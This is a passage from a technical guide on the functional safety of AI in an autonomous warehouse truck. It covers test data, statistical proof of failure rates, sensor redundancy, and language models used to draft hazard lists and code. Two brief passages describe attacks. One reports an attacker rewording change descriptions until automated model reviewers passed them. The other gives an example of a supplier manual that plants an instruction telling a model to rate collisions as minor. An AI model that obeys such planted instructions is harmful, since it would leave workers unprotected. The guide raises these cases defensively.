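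The fourth question requires test data that are independent of the training data. The truck's camera takes ten images a second, so a random split would put almost identical images in both sets and inflate the network's test score. Splitting the images by day, aisle and person avoids this.

Average results can hide failures on any of these points. If 1% of the people in the test images are crouching, a network that misses all of them and detects everyone else still scores 99%. The developer should therefore report results separately for each hazard.

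### Choosing combinations for the truck

Suppose the hazard analysis produces five attributes: three lighting conditions, four kinds of clothing, four postures, three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden) and two floor types. Together they make 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations.

Pairwise coverage requires much less, because each possible pair of values, such as "dim light" and "crouching", only has to appear in at least one test case. Clothing and posture alone form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and a case can contain only one of them, so the developer needs at least 16 cases. A well-chosen set of 16 covers all 101 pairs. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures result from interactions between only a few factors.

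This assumption is risky for the truck. In a set of 16 cases, each pairing of clothing and posture appears only once. The set therefore includes a worker crouching in dark clothing in only one of the three lighting conditions, which may not be dim light, where detection is hardest. The five attributes allow 314 combinations of three values. Sixteen cases can cover at most 160 of these, and covering them all takes at least 48 cases.

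A single gap can push the failure rate above the permitted limit. If the network always misses one combination, and that combination accounts for one in 10,000 encounters, the truck fails to detect someone once every 5,000 hours, which is 200 times the permitted rate.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) shows for models that answer questions about images. If the truck's developer combined lighting and floor type into one factor with six values, pairwise coverage would need at least 24 cases. Those cases would cover every combination of lighting, floor and clothing, which the set of 16 cannot do. Redefining the factors cannot cover an attribute that the hazard analysis missed, such as a person carrying a large box. Coverage is also a poor substitute for finding faults. *M³-Test* cites evidence that activating more of a network's neurons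 does not necessarily reveal more defects, and it evaluates tests by the failures they expose.

For the truck, the developer should test all 288 combinations. At 100 images each, the total is 28,800, which a team could stage in a warehouse. Pairwise coverage becomes useful as the list of attributes grows. Five more attributes with four values each would raise the total to 294,912 combinations, but a pairwise set would still need only a few dozen cases.

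### How much to do

Annex C grades the measures by whether the requirements are low, middle or high. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Subject | Low | Middle adds | High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking hazards to data | Record the main causes of lost safety and reflect them in the attributes | Analyse risks in the whole system and what makes its surroundings hard to learn; record the reasons for each attribute | Study earlier analyses by the team and others; use methods such as fault trees |
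| Coverage | Some data for each major risk factor and for combinations that create a risk | Pairwise coverage, in principle, of particularly relevant risk factors | A coverage standard for each risk, such as all pairs or all triples |
| Diversity | Check sources and collection methods for bias | Estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with that | Measure diversity within each case, for example by looking for unwanted correlations |
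| Robustness | Regularisation, cross-validation, randomised training, trying different model sizes | Adversarial training, smoothing, tests with adversarial examples | Maximum safe radius; formally checked robust training |

The robustness measures address stability. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cross-validation trains it several times and holds back a different part of the data for testing each time. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network, and adversarial training adds them to the training data. The maximum safe radius is how far an input can change before the output might change. It usually measures small changes to pixels, so a large radius around an image of a standing worker does not guarantee that the output will stay the same if the worker crouches.

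The annex does not link its three levels to safety integrity levels (SILs). If a network alone commands the stop in a SIL 2 function, the high level is the sensible choice, because a person the network misses has no other protection. A loophole in the annex allows developers who can't obtain enough training data for a case to relax the coverage standard and check that case individually in system tests. An assessor should ask for a list of these cases, because they are likely to be the rare and dangerous ones.

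### Failures in the training process

Good data can still produce a bad network if something goes wrong during training. TR 5469 suggests process failure mode and effects analysis (process FMEA), in which a team goes through each step of a process and asks how it could fail, what the failure would cause, and how to prevent or detect it. The report describes the method only briefly, as a way to eliminate bias and limitations in training. An excerpt from a process FMEA for the truck might look like this.

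| Step | Possible failure | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | The team photographs only the day shift | The network misses people in dim light | Count the images for each lighting condition |
| Labelling | Annotators leave out people who are half hidden | The network learns to ignore them | Have a second person label the images independently |
| Splitting the data | Neighbouring images enter both the training and test sets | The test results are too good | Split by day, aisle and person |
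| Training | The developer stops when average accuracy levels off | The network detects rare postures poorly | Review the results for each posture |
| Installation | Compressing the network changes its outputs | The truck runs a network that nobody has tested | Repeat the tests on the truck's computer |

Labelling needs particular care because a wrong label affects both training and testing. If annotators leave half-hidden people unlabelled in the test set as well as the training set, the network's failure to detect them will not count as an error. In the automotive example in Annex B, two annotators label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%.

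### A braking system taken through the chain

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed such a chain for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The detector was YOLOv5s, a small, widely used image network trained on a general collection of photographs. The team varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, distance, direction and clothing, and counted failures only in scenarios within the intended conditions of use. The car consistently failed to brake for children, even in good weather. Fog and low contrast also caused failures.

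The researchers traced each failure to an assumption in the requirements, such as "the pedestrian is visible", and tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances persisted |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
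| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The results support deriving data requirements from hazards. The larger network improved the average score but did not eliminate the dangerous failures, while data chosen for a specific hazard did. The team attributes the remaining late braking to the larger network's longer calculation time, but delay alone is unlikely to explain it, because calculation time rose by only 1.6 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm.

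The improvement from the 1,000 examples may also be smaller in the real world. The original network had learned from photographs, whereas the new examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the corrected detector may partly have learned what simulated children look like. The tests had few runs too. The original fog experiment had five for each type of pedestrian, and a system that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five about one time in six. The study shows that the procedure can find and correct a gap in the data, but not that the corrected detector is safe enough for a vehicle.

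The remedies also worked against each other. Changing the network and its thresholds reduced the number of undetected children but caused more unnecessary braking. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts a similar procedure to AI that learns by trial and error, also sends developers back to earlier stages, including the data, when verification fails. Bennaceur and colleagues warn that repeated corrections may never produce a system that meets every requirement. Developers should therefore decide in advance when to stop retraining and instead restrict the truck's speed or area of use.

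### What explanations can add

Explainable AI aims to show people which factors influenced a decision. For an image network, the explanation is often a heat map of the parts of the image that contributed most to the output.

Heat maps are useful for showing when a network gets the right answer by relying on the wrong features. Suppose the truck's network detects every worker in the test images, but the maps highlight only their reflective vests. The developer then knows to collect images of people without vests, whom the hazard analysis may have overlooked. TR 5469 also suggests using explanations to check whether the data are complete and, if the truck recorded the images, to investigate accidents.

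Heat maps are much weaker as evidence that a network is safe. Each one applies to a single decision, so a thousand sensible maps don't rule out a mistake on the next image. A heat map may also mislead, because a clear and coherent explanation can still be inaccurate or incomplete. TR 5469 warns that understanding the middle layers of a network does not justify a claim of safe behaviour, since processes in other layers remain unexplained. An unfavourable heat map should therefore count against the network and prompt more tests, but a favourable one should not replace any tests.

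Explanations could contribute more if they led to a simpler design. Engineers can sometimes extract a rule from a trained model and write it as conventional software, which they can verify under the existing standards. This might work for the model that predicts braking distance, but is much less likely to work for one that recognises people.

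## Working out how much testing a failure-rate claim needs

With two encounters an hour, the truck's network may miss at most one person in two million. How many encounters must a developer test before claiming that the network stays within this limit?

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the network misses a fraction p of the people it encounters, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without a miss is unlikely if p is large, so such a run is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that would produce the observed run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p when p is small. A test of n encounters without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

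Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply this rule to the limits in IEC 61508. A function that runs continuously needs 300,000 hours without failure to support a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 300 million hours to support 10⁻⁸.

For the truck, 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) is 6 million encounters. The table also shows how many encounters the developer needs if the network misses someone during the test.

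| Misses during the test | Encounters needed at 95% confidence | Operating hours | Years for one truck | Chance that a network ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 million | 3.0 million | 342 | 74% |
| 1 | 9.5 million | 4.7 million | 542 | 92% |
| 2 | 12.6 million | 6.3 million | 719 | 97% |

A network that only just meets the limit would fail each of these tests 95% of the time. The developer therefore needs a network much better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

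The developer also has to choose a row before the test starts. A developer who plans for 6 million encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 9.5 million gives a barely adequate network two chances to pass. The network's probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, so the confidence is no longer 95%. If the developer retrains the network after the miss, the count restarts from zero.

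### Whether an hourly rate suits a network

Expressing missed detections of people as an hourly failure rate is contestable, because IEC 61508 uses such rates for random hardware failures and relies on prescribed methods for software. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this difference in treatment odd, because the whole safety function has to meet its rate, which limits the software's failure rate whether or not anybody checks it. They know of very few projects that have adequately demonstrated to an assessor that their software meets this limit, and think doing so should be routine.

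*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes how BMW developed its first car that drives itself without the driver watching the road, takes a middle position. It leaves programming errors to the prescribed methods, because no statistical method for software reliability is broadly accepted. It applies statistics to shortfalls in performance, such as a sensor that detects a pedestrian too late. This division works well for the truck, because engineers can count how often it misses a person, and can find and remove errors in the code that sends the stop command.

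Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, go further and count the AI's mistakes toward the limit on random failures. Their example program sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. A SIL 1 function in low-demand mode may fail on up to 10% of demands, so they allow 5% for the hardware and 5% for the program. Half of the program's share (2.5%) covers wrong classifications, calculated with pessimistic estimates of what the program learned from its sample. The other half covers the chance that those estimates were still too optimistic.

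Splitting the truck's budget equally between hardware and network would halve the permitted miss rate and double the test to 12 million encounters. The rest of the method is harder to apply to the truck. Braband and Schäbe could calculate the error because they assumed the measurements follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable formula for images of people in a warehouse. They acknowledge this gap and challenge researchers to make a safety argument for a classifier of points in two dimensions when the underlying model is unknown.

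### How the assumptions fail

The zero-failure rule requires independent trials. Ten images of one person count as a single trial, and even separate encounters can be too similar to be independent. If the test warehouse employs 40 people, each accounts for about 150,000 of the 6 million encounters. The test then provides strong evidence about those 40 people but little about a temporary worker in unfamiliar clothing.

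Trials are also not independent if the software carries information from one to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of the Linux operating system, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so even a restart does not return it to a defined state. If the truck's software tracks people from image to image, it has to return to a known state between encounters.

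The test conditions must match the conditions of use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" is not enough. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs at the old site but occasionally does at the new one, a perfect record at the old site is no help in predicting failures in that mode. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

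A more ordinary mismatch would also invalidate the truck's result. Suppose the network misses one crouching person in 10,000 and nobody else, and that one person in 1,000 crouches in the test warehouse. The miss rate there is one in 10 million, well within the limit, and the network has a 55% chance of completing the 6 million encounters without a miss. At a customer's site where one person in 100 crouches, the same network misses one person in a million, twice the permitted rate.

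The model must also stay unchanged during testing. A fleet of 100 trucks needs 3.4 years to encounter 6 million people, and few developers would leave a network unchanged for that long. Updating the camera firmware or compressing the network also changes the system being tested, even if nobody retrains the network.

Finally, the calculation holds only if observers record every failure. If a worker steps aside in time, observers may not report that the truck would have failed to stop. If they record only half the misses, the developer needs 12 million encounters without a recorded miss to support the same claim.

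### The classic case against testing alone

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set out the best-known argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

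Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which developers remove faults one at a time and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extrapolated this trend and calculated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and that finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. A developer who repeatedly retrains the truck's network and projects the falling miss rate forward is extrapolating in the same way, and retraining can also introduce new failures.

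Littlewood and Strigini published a similar argument in the same year. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

How far these arguments apply depends on the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli call a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliable" and rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ "moderate". SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions in high-demand mode fall in the ultrareliable range, where testing alone is not a feasible way to show that the target is met. The truck's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour is moderate, so a test is conceivable but very expensive. Ladkin and Littlewood see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2 and above, which includes the truck.

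Later work has answered part of the argument by adding other evidence to the test results. Ladkin and Littlewood cite two examples from 2013. Bishop showed that external safeguards, together with the correction of faults after they cause failures, can limit the expected number of accidents. Strigini and Povyakalo combined test results with evidence that the software contains no faults. Both approaches help more with conventional code than with the truck's network, because retraining doesn't reliably remove a fault and nobody can plausibly claim that a network that recognises people is free of faults.

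Braband and Schäbe also consider relying on a record of past use, but doubt that many developers could accumulate enough hours. They quote 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, ten times what the zero-failure rule gives for the upper limit of that level. They propose having a simple conventional system check every dangerous decision, or using the AI only where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone.

### Testing faster, and what a simulator has to prove

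Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument, for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets their target, while one with one input a month needs 16 days. They set this exception aside because real-time systems seldom qualify.

The truck qualifies if each encounter counts as one input. The network has about a second to detect each person, so one computer could replay 6 million encounters in 69 days. The difficulty is obtaining 6 million different, realistic encounters and knowing the right answer for each. Staging them at one a minute would take one truck more than 11 years.

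A simulator can generate the encounters, but the developer then has to show that the network reacts to simulated people as it does to real ones. One way to check is to stage 1,000 real encounters, rebuild each in the simulator and compare the results. If all 1,000 agree, the zero-failure rule supports a claim that the disagreement rate is below 0.3%. That limit is 6,000 times the miss rate the developer wants to demonstrate, so the network could pass every simulated test and still miss far more real people than the target allows. Simulated images are useful for finding failures, but passing a simulated test is weak evidence that failures are as rare as one in two million.

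BMW's framework largely avoids this problem by simulating braking, which is easier. Its engineers measure on a test track how far away each sensor detects an obstacle and how often it fails to detect one. The simulation draws detection distances and failures from these measurements and calculates whether the car stops in time. The physics of braking is well understood, and the engineers can compare a sample of simulated runs with the real car's behaviour. The result still depends on how well the track represents the road, and a more detailed simulation of the brakes would not make the track more representative.

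### Concentrating on rare cases and using earlier evidence

Oversampling means testing a rare, dangerous case more often than it occurs in use and correcting for this in the calculation. Suppose people crouching in dim light make up one in 10,000 encounters, and the developer allocates half of the permitted misses to this case. The network may then miss one in 400 of these people, so 1,200 staged encounters without a miss are enough. In normal operation, the truck would take 12 million encounters, on average, to meet 1,200 such people.

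The reduction in testing depends on knowing how common the case is. If it occurs ten times as often as the developer believed, the network is allowed to miss only one in 4,000, and 1,200 encounters are far too few to test that. Oversampling also doesn't reduce the testing needed for ordinary encounters, which have to stay within the other half of the limit and need 12 million trials of their own. Two separate claims at 95% confidence give less than 95% confidence that both are true, so the actual numbers would be somewhat higher.

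Bayesian statistics can reduce the number of new trials by using earlier evidence to set a prior estimate, which test results then update. BMW's framework starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, so its estimate after f failures in n trials is (f + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Meeting a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ then takes about 2 million trials without a failure, a third of the number needed under the zero-failure rule.

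This approach needs fewer trials only because it supports a weaker claim. The formula gives the average of the plausible failure probabilities, and after 2 million trials without a failure there is still a 37% chance that the true value exceeds the limit. An average is reasonable for predicting the number of accidents in a large fleet, but an assessor who wants confidence that this particular network meets its limit should ask for the 6 million trials. A more favourable starting estimate would reduce either number, but the developer would have to justify it. Test results from an earlier version of the network are weak support if retraining has changed its behaviour.

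### Dividing the target among components

In this framework, testing components separately reduces the amount of testing needed the most. The main example is a car in a traffic jam that meets another vehicle partly blocking its lane. In the illustrative figures, this happens once in 50 hours, one collision in ten is fatal, and the scenario may cause at most one death in a billion hours. The car may therefore fail to react in at most one encounter in two million, the same limit as the truck's.

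Repeating the scenario 2 million times on a test track would be impractical, so the design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), and brakes when at least two of them detect the obstacle. In a simpler example of the same arrangement, the sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. The formula gives failure probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, though a later example in the document prints these probabilities ten times too low. If the sensors fail independently, at least two fail in about 1.1 encounters in 100,000. Testing the system only as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so evaluating each sensor separately reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of 100.

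That result is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane. By the same formula, about 2,450 encounters without a miss by any of the three sensors would be enough, again provided that the sensors fail independently.

The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause blinds two sensors in one encounter in 100,000, the failure rate from that cause alone is 20 times the limit. Showing by testing that shared causes are rarer than one in two million would again take the original 2 or 6 million encounters, which is essentially Butler and Finelli's objection to the method. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

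Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska are more optimistic in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023). They conclude that a single machine-learning channel cannot reach the failure rates required for SIL 3 on a driverless freight train, and propose two channels, one of them without AI. They would use a statistical test to verify that the channels are independent. Such a test can expose a strong connection between the channels, but 10,000 encounters without a joint failure only support a joint failure rate below 3 in 10,000.

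BMW's framework relies more on engineering judgement. The sensors use different physical principles, and the developers train them on separate data. The team then looks for shared causes of failure, such as stationary objects that are hard for both radar and lidar to distinguish from the background, and includes them in the risk model as a network of linked probabilities. According to the document, failures are too rare to measure the remaining dependence easily. The credibility of the factor of 100 therefore depends on how well the team has searched for shared causes.

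The calculation is useful even when the result is bad. In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters give a rate of 1.1 serious or fatal injuries per million hours, over seven times the rate assumed for human drivers. According to the analysis, most of this risk comes from the car's speed, so the remedy is to limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Lowering the truck's speed may also cost less than running another million test encounters.

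If the developer still wants direct evidence, the trucks can collect it in normal service while a conventional scanner still handles stopping. The network runs without controlling the trucks, and the scanner detects most of the people the network misses. With 100 trucks, this takes the same 3.4 years, and the result applies only to the version of the network that ran throughout.

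## Using AI tools to develop safety functions

An AI system can affect the truck's safety without being on board. For example, a conventional laser scanner might stop the truck, but the developer might use a large language model to draft the hazard list, write the code that turns a scanner signal into a stop command, and write the tests for that code. TR 5469 covers such uses at usage levels B1 and B2.

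A general-purpose model would be excluded at these levels because it is a Class III technology. Engineers can get around this by relying on checks of the output instead of on the model, as with the scanner settings from an offline tool. This works only to the extent that they can check the output completely, which is much easier for 200 lines of code than for a hazard list.

### Tool classes in IEC 61508

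IEC 61508 classifies development tools by how their errors can affect the finished software. The definitions come from *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation on qualifying such tools. The last column below is an interpretation, because the standard's 2010 edition predates language models.

| Class | What the tool does | Conventional example | Language model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute, even indirectly, to the executable code or its data | Text editor; requirements tool that generates no code | Drafting a hazard list |
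| T2 | It supports testing or verification, so its errors can hide a defect but not create one | Static analysis tool | Writing tests; reviewing code |
| T3 | Its output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code or its data | Optimising compiler | Writing code |

For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. A compiler has a specification because the programming language's definition fixes what each statement must do. No document specifies what code a language model should produce from a given prompt, so the developer can't qualify the model like a compiler and should treat its code as a draft.

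The software that trains a neural network is arguably T3 as well, since the network's parameters are data in the safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that certified training tools are hard to find, because developers usually train networks with off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow. But it says that TensorRT, which converts the trained model into the form that runs on the machine, is certified.

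T1 tools need no qualification. EL-Sayed criticises the standard for also requiring no analysis of what their errors could cause, even where those errors affect safety. For example, if the model omits the truck tipping over in a bend from the hazard list, nobody specifies a safety function against it, so there is no code for that function to review or test. The standard gives a requirements tool as an example of T1, which makes it hard to argue that a hazard list belongs in T3 because it contributes indirectly to the code.

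### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 addresses the problem more directly because it considers how developers use a tool. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that the developer first determines, for each use, whether an error in the tool could affect safety. If it could, the developer estimates how likely the team is to prevent or detect the error. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

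| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the team would prevent or detect it | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Lower | TCL3 | Required |

Methods of qualifying a tool include validating it, evaluating how its maker developed it and citing a record of successful use. A TCL1 rating avoids this work, but Validas, a company that qualifies tools, warns in *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* that the developer must then verify everything the tool produces.

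The same language model can therefore have different TCLs on one project. TCL1 is defensible if engineers review the code it writes line by line and test it against the requirements, but the model is closer to TCL3 if they only skim the code. When the model writes a hazard list, TCL3 is the natural result unless somebody searches for hazards separately, because later work is unlikely to reveal a missing hazard. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) likewise expects several machine-learning tools to reach TCL2 or TCL3, because other means rarely catch their errors.

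The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably adopt a similar approach. In the draft that EL-Sayed describes, the required confidence in a tool depends on whether the user can detect errors in the tool's own output, only in data derived from it, or in neither. If the draft's four grades of safety impact correspond to SILs, as the title of its table suggests, a tool that generates part of a SIL 2 function needs no qualification in the first case, the lowest of four grades of qualification in the second, and the next grade up in the third. At SIL 3, each case moves up one grade, so the third case requires the third grade. For that grade, the draft highly recommends evidence of how the maker specified and verified the tool, which the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to supply.

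The draft still exempts tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors. A developer who wanted this exemption for a hazard-listing model would at least have to justify the comparison with human errors. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 3, puts the scheme in a normative annex, so it would be binding. The wording may have changed since that draft.

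### How language models perform in hazard analysis

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses and tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of them. All the cases involve the same malfunction, a car producing unintended drive force, in different traffic situations.

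Each model received the situation and three solved examples. It had to describe the hazardous event and name the people at risk. It also had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries would be, and how well the people involved could avert them, which ISO 26262 calls controllability. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The researchers compared the answers with those of certified engineers. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of these reference answers, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

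The models were good at naming the people at risk. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, 16 scored above 0.93 out of 1. They were much worse at describing the chain of events leading to the accident, for which the best score was 0.20. The paper's conclusion that the models generally describe hazardous events well is therefore too generous. The models often left out details such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one printed example, the experts' description includes a downhill road and the model's does not, but the situation as printed doesn't mention a slope either. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect information that the models weren't given.

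The risk ratings were also poor. The best ASIL score was 0.261, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few fixed rules based on speed, position and similar facts scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations. For controllability, the rules scored better than 13 of the 18.

The most worrying error is a QM rating for a case that the experts rated A, B or C, because it removes the requirement for a safety function. The models made this error in 14.9% of such cases when they answered directly and in 41.0% when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first, even though written reasoning may reassure a reviewer. Other errors would only add expense. For example, one model assigned ASIL D where the experts had assigned B, for a pedestrian 33 m ahead of a car that was already slowing down.

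*SAFARI* supplies every situation to the models, so it doesn't measure whether they would have identified those situations themselves. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for a tool that helps with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions. They claim high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. But comparing the tool's output with human analyses can't reveal hazards that both the tool and the people missed.

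### How they perform in writing code

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, had models write 822 functions from the production software of AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro and three versions of Qwen3-32B, two of them trained further on AUMOVIO's code. Each prompt contained the function's interface, its requirements and a set of coding rules. Simple pattern checkers then counted rule violations in the generated functions and in the ones AUMOVIO's engineers had written.

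For C functions, Qwen3-32B without further training averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules and 0.54 of the architecture rules. Further training reduced violations in C++ but increased them in C. The generated C code scored better than the engineers' code, which was already in use.

The researchers attribute this to what the checkers test for. The prompts contained the same rules that the checkers applied, and the checkers leave out any rule that requires following data through the program. For example, a pattern checker can confirm that the truck's code tests a value before using it, but not that the value comes from the current scan rather than the previous one. The evaluation measured rule violations and speed and included a trial with nine developers, so it doesn't show how many functions met their requirements.

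Results can be much worse when the prompt doesn't include the rules. According to Zinovyeva and colleagues, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) found that, by default, popular models produced no code that complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. The study tested models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

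### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

A reviewer can reject a false entry in a hazard list by reading it. If the list includes a hydraulic oil leak but the truck's lifting gear is electric, the reviewer can strike out the entry in a minute. But to notice an omission, the reviewer has to think of the missing hazard, which means repeating part of the search. A long, fluent list makes repeating the search seem less necessary.

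Links between entries help reviewers find some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool, built on language models, that analysed itself. It listed losing the links between losses, hazards and constraints as a hazard, because reviewers then can't detect gaps in coverage. The links let a reviewer see that a loss such as "worker crushed against a rack" has no hazard linked to it. But if three hazards are already linked to that loss, the links don't show that a fourth is missing.

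Comparing two separate hazard searches gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose an engineer finds 30 hazards for the truck and a model finds 24, with 18 in common.

| | Model found it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer found it | 18 | 12 |
| Engineer missed it | 6 | About 4 (estimated) |

The engineer and the model together found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards. The model found 18 of the engineer's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total, so neither has found about 4 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

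The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the model is as likely to find a hazard the engineer missed as one the engineer found. In practice, both tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose both worked from a description of the truck that leaves out battery charging, which poses 10 further hazards. The counts and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the real total is 50, so both missed 14 hazards.

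Showing the model the engineer's list has a similar effect. If the model copies 6 more of the engineer's hazards, its list grows to 30, with 24 in common. The estimated total falls to 37.5 and the number missing to 1.5, although nobody has found anything new. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the developer tells the model to concentrate on hazards that engineers tend to overlook, the two lists overlap less and the estimate rises.

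Matching the entries takes judgement too. "Truck hits a person" and "truck hits a person crouching behind a pallet" might be one hazard or two. If a stricter reviewer accepts only 15 matches, the estimate rises to 48 hazards, with 9 missing. The reviewer should also remove false entries before making the estimate. If 4 of the 6 hazards that only the model found are not real, removing them lowers the estimate to about 33 hazards, with 1 missing.

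Even with perfect independence and matching, the counts are so small that, at 95% confidence, they rule out only totals of 49 or more hazards, so as many as 12 could be missing. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop searching, though a high one is a good reason to continue.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The first thing to ask for is an independent check of every output. Code should get the same review and testing as a human programmer's work. For hazards, someone who hasn't yet seen the model's list should do a separate search, and each entry on the list should also be reviewed.

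A second language model is a weak substitute for this check. The draft of IEC 61508 Part 4 distinguishes direct verification, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which may. A review by another model is indirect, and models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research in which the way a change was described swayed automated reviewers, and an attacker who could keep rewording the description got past them in every case tested. They also cite evidence that models gain only modestly from repairing their own code. In their own system, developers can therefore start the checking tool themselves, without waiting for the model. In the two-week trial, developers used this tool the most, including on code they had written themselves.

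The reviewer should also ask for a fixed model version. IEC 61508 requires the developer to qualify each new version of a T2 or T3 tool, and a provider may update an online model without the developer noticing. The team's knowledge of one version's typical errors may not apply to the next. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* names the two models used in its self-analysis and fixes the settings that control randomness. This makes the result easier to reproduce, but a repeat run that gives the same list will have the same omissions.

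Saved prompts and outputs let the reviewer look for faults that aren't visible in the final list. The same self-analysis includes two such faults. Details from an earlier project may leak into the current one, and the model may follow instructions in a document that the developer supplies. For instance, a sentence in a supplier's manual might tell the model to rate collisions as minor. The developer should therefore save the supplied documents too. The developer should also save any outputs the team rejected, because the reviewer needs to know if an engineer ran the prompt five times and kept the shortest list.

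Finally, the model that wrote the code should not also write the tests for it. Suppose the truck must stop for any object less than 2.6 m ahead of its front edge, and its scanner sits 0.4 m behind that edge. The model writes code that measures the 2.6 m from the scanner, then writes a test that makes the same mistake. The code passes, but the truck reacts only when the object is 2.2 m from its front edge, and hits it at about 0.9 m/s. An engineer who wrote the test from the requirement, and placed a dummy 2.5 m ahead of the front edge, would have found the error.

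If a different model writes the tests, the developer can estimate how many faults the tests miss by inserting known faults into a copy of the code. If the tests catch 40 of 50 inserted faults, they probably miss about a fifth of similar ones. The result is a poor guide to other kinds of fault, because tests that catch every reversed sign or deleted line may still miss a distance measured from the wrong end of the truck.

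## Keeping an AI controller within safe limits

When a language model writes code, engineers can check it before release because the code then stays fixed. A learned controller that drives a truck issues new commands many times a second, so the check has to run on the truck. Suppose the controller chooses the truck's speed, and a conventional laser scanner measures the distance to anyone ahead. Fairly simple software can block any command that would leave the truck unable to stop in time, so the developer does not have to prove that every command is a good one.

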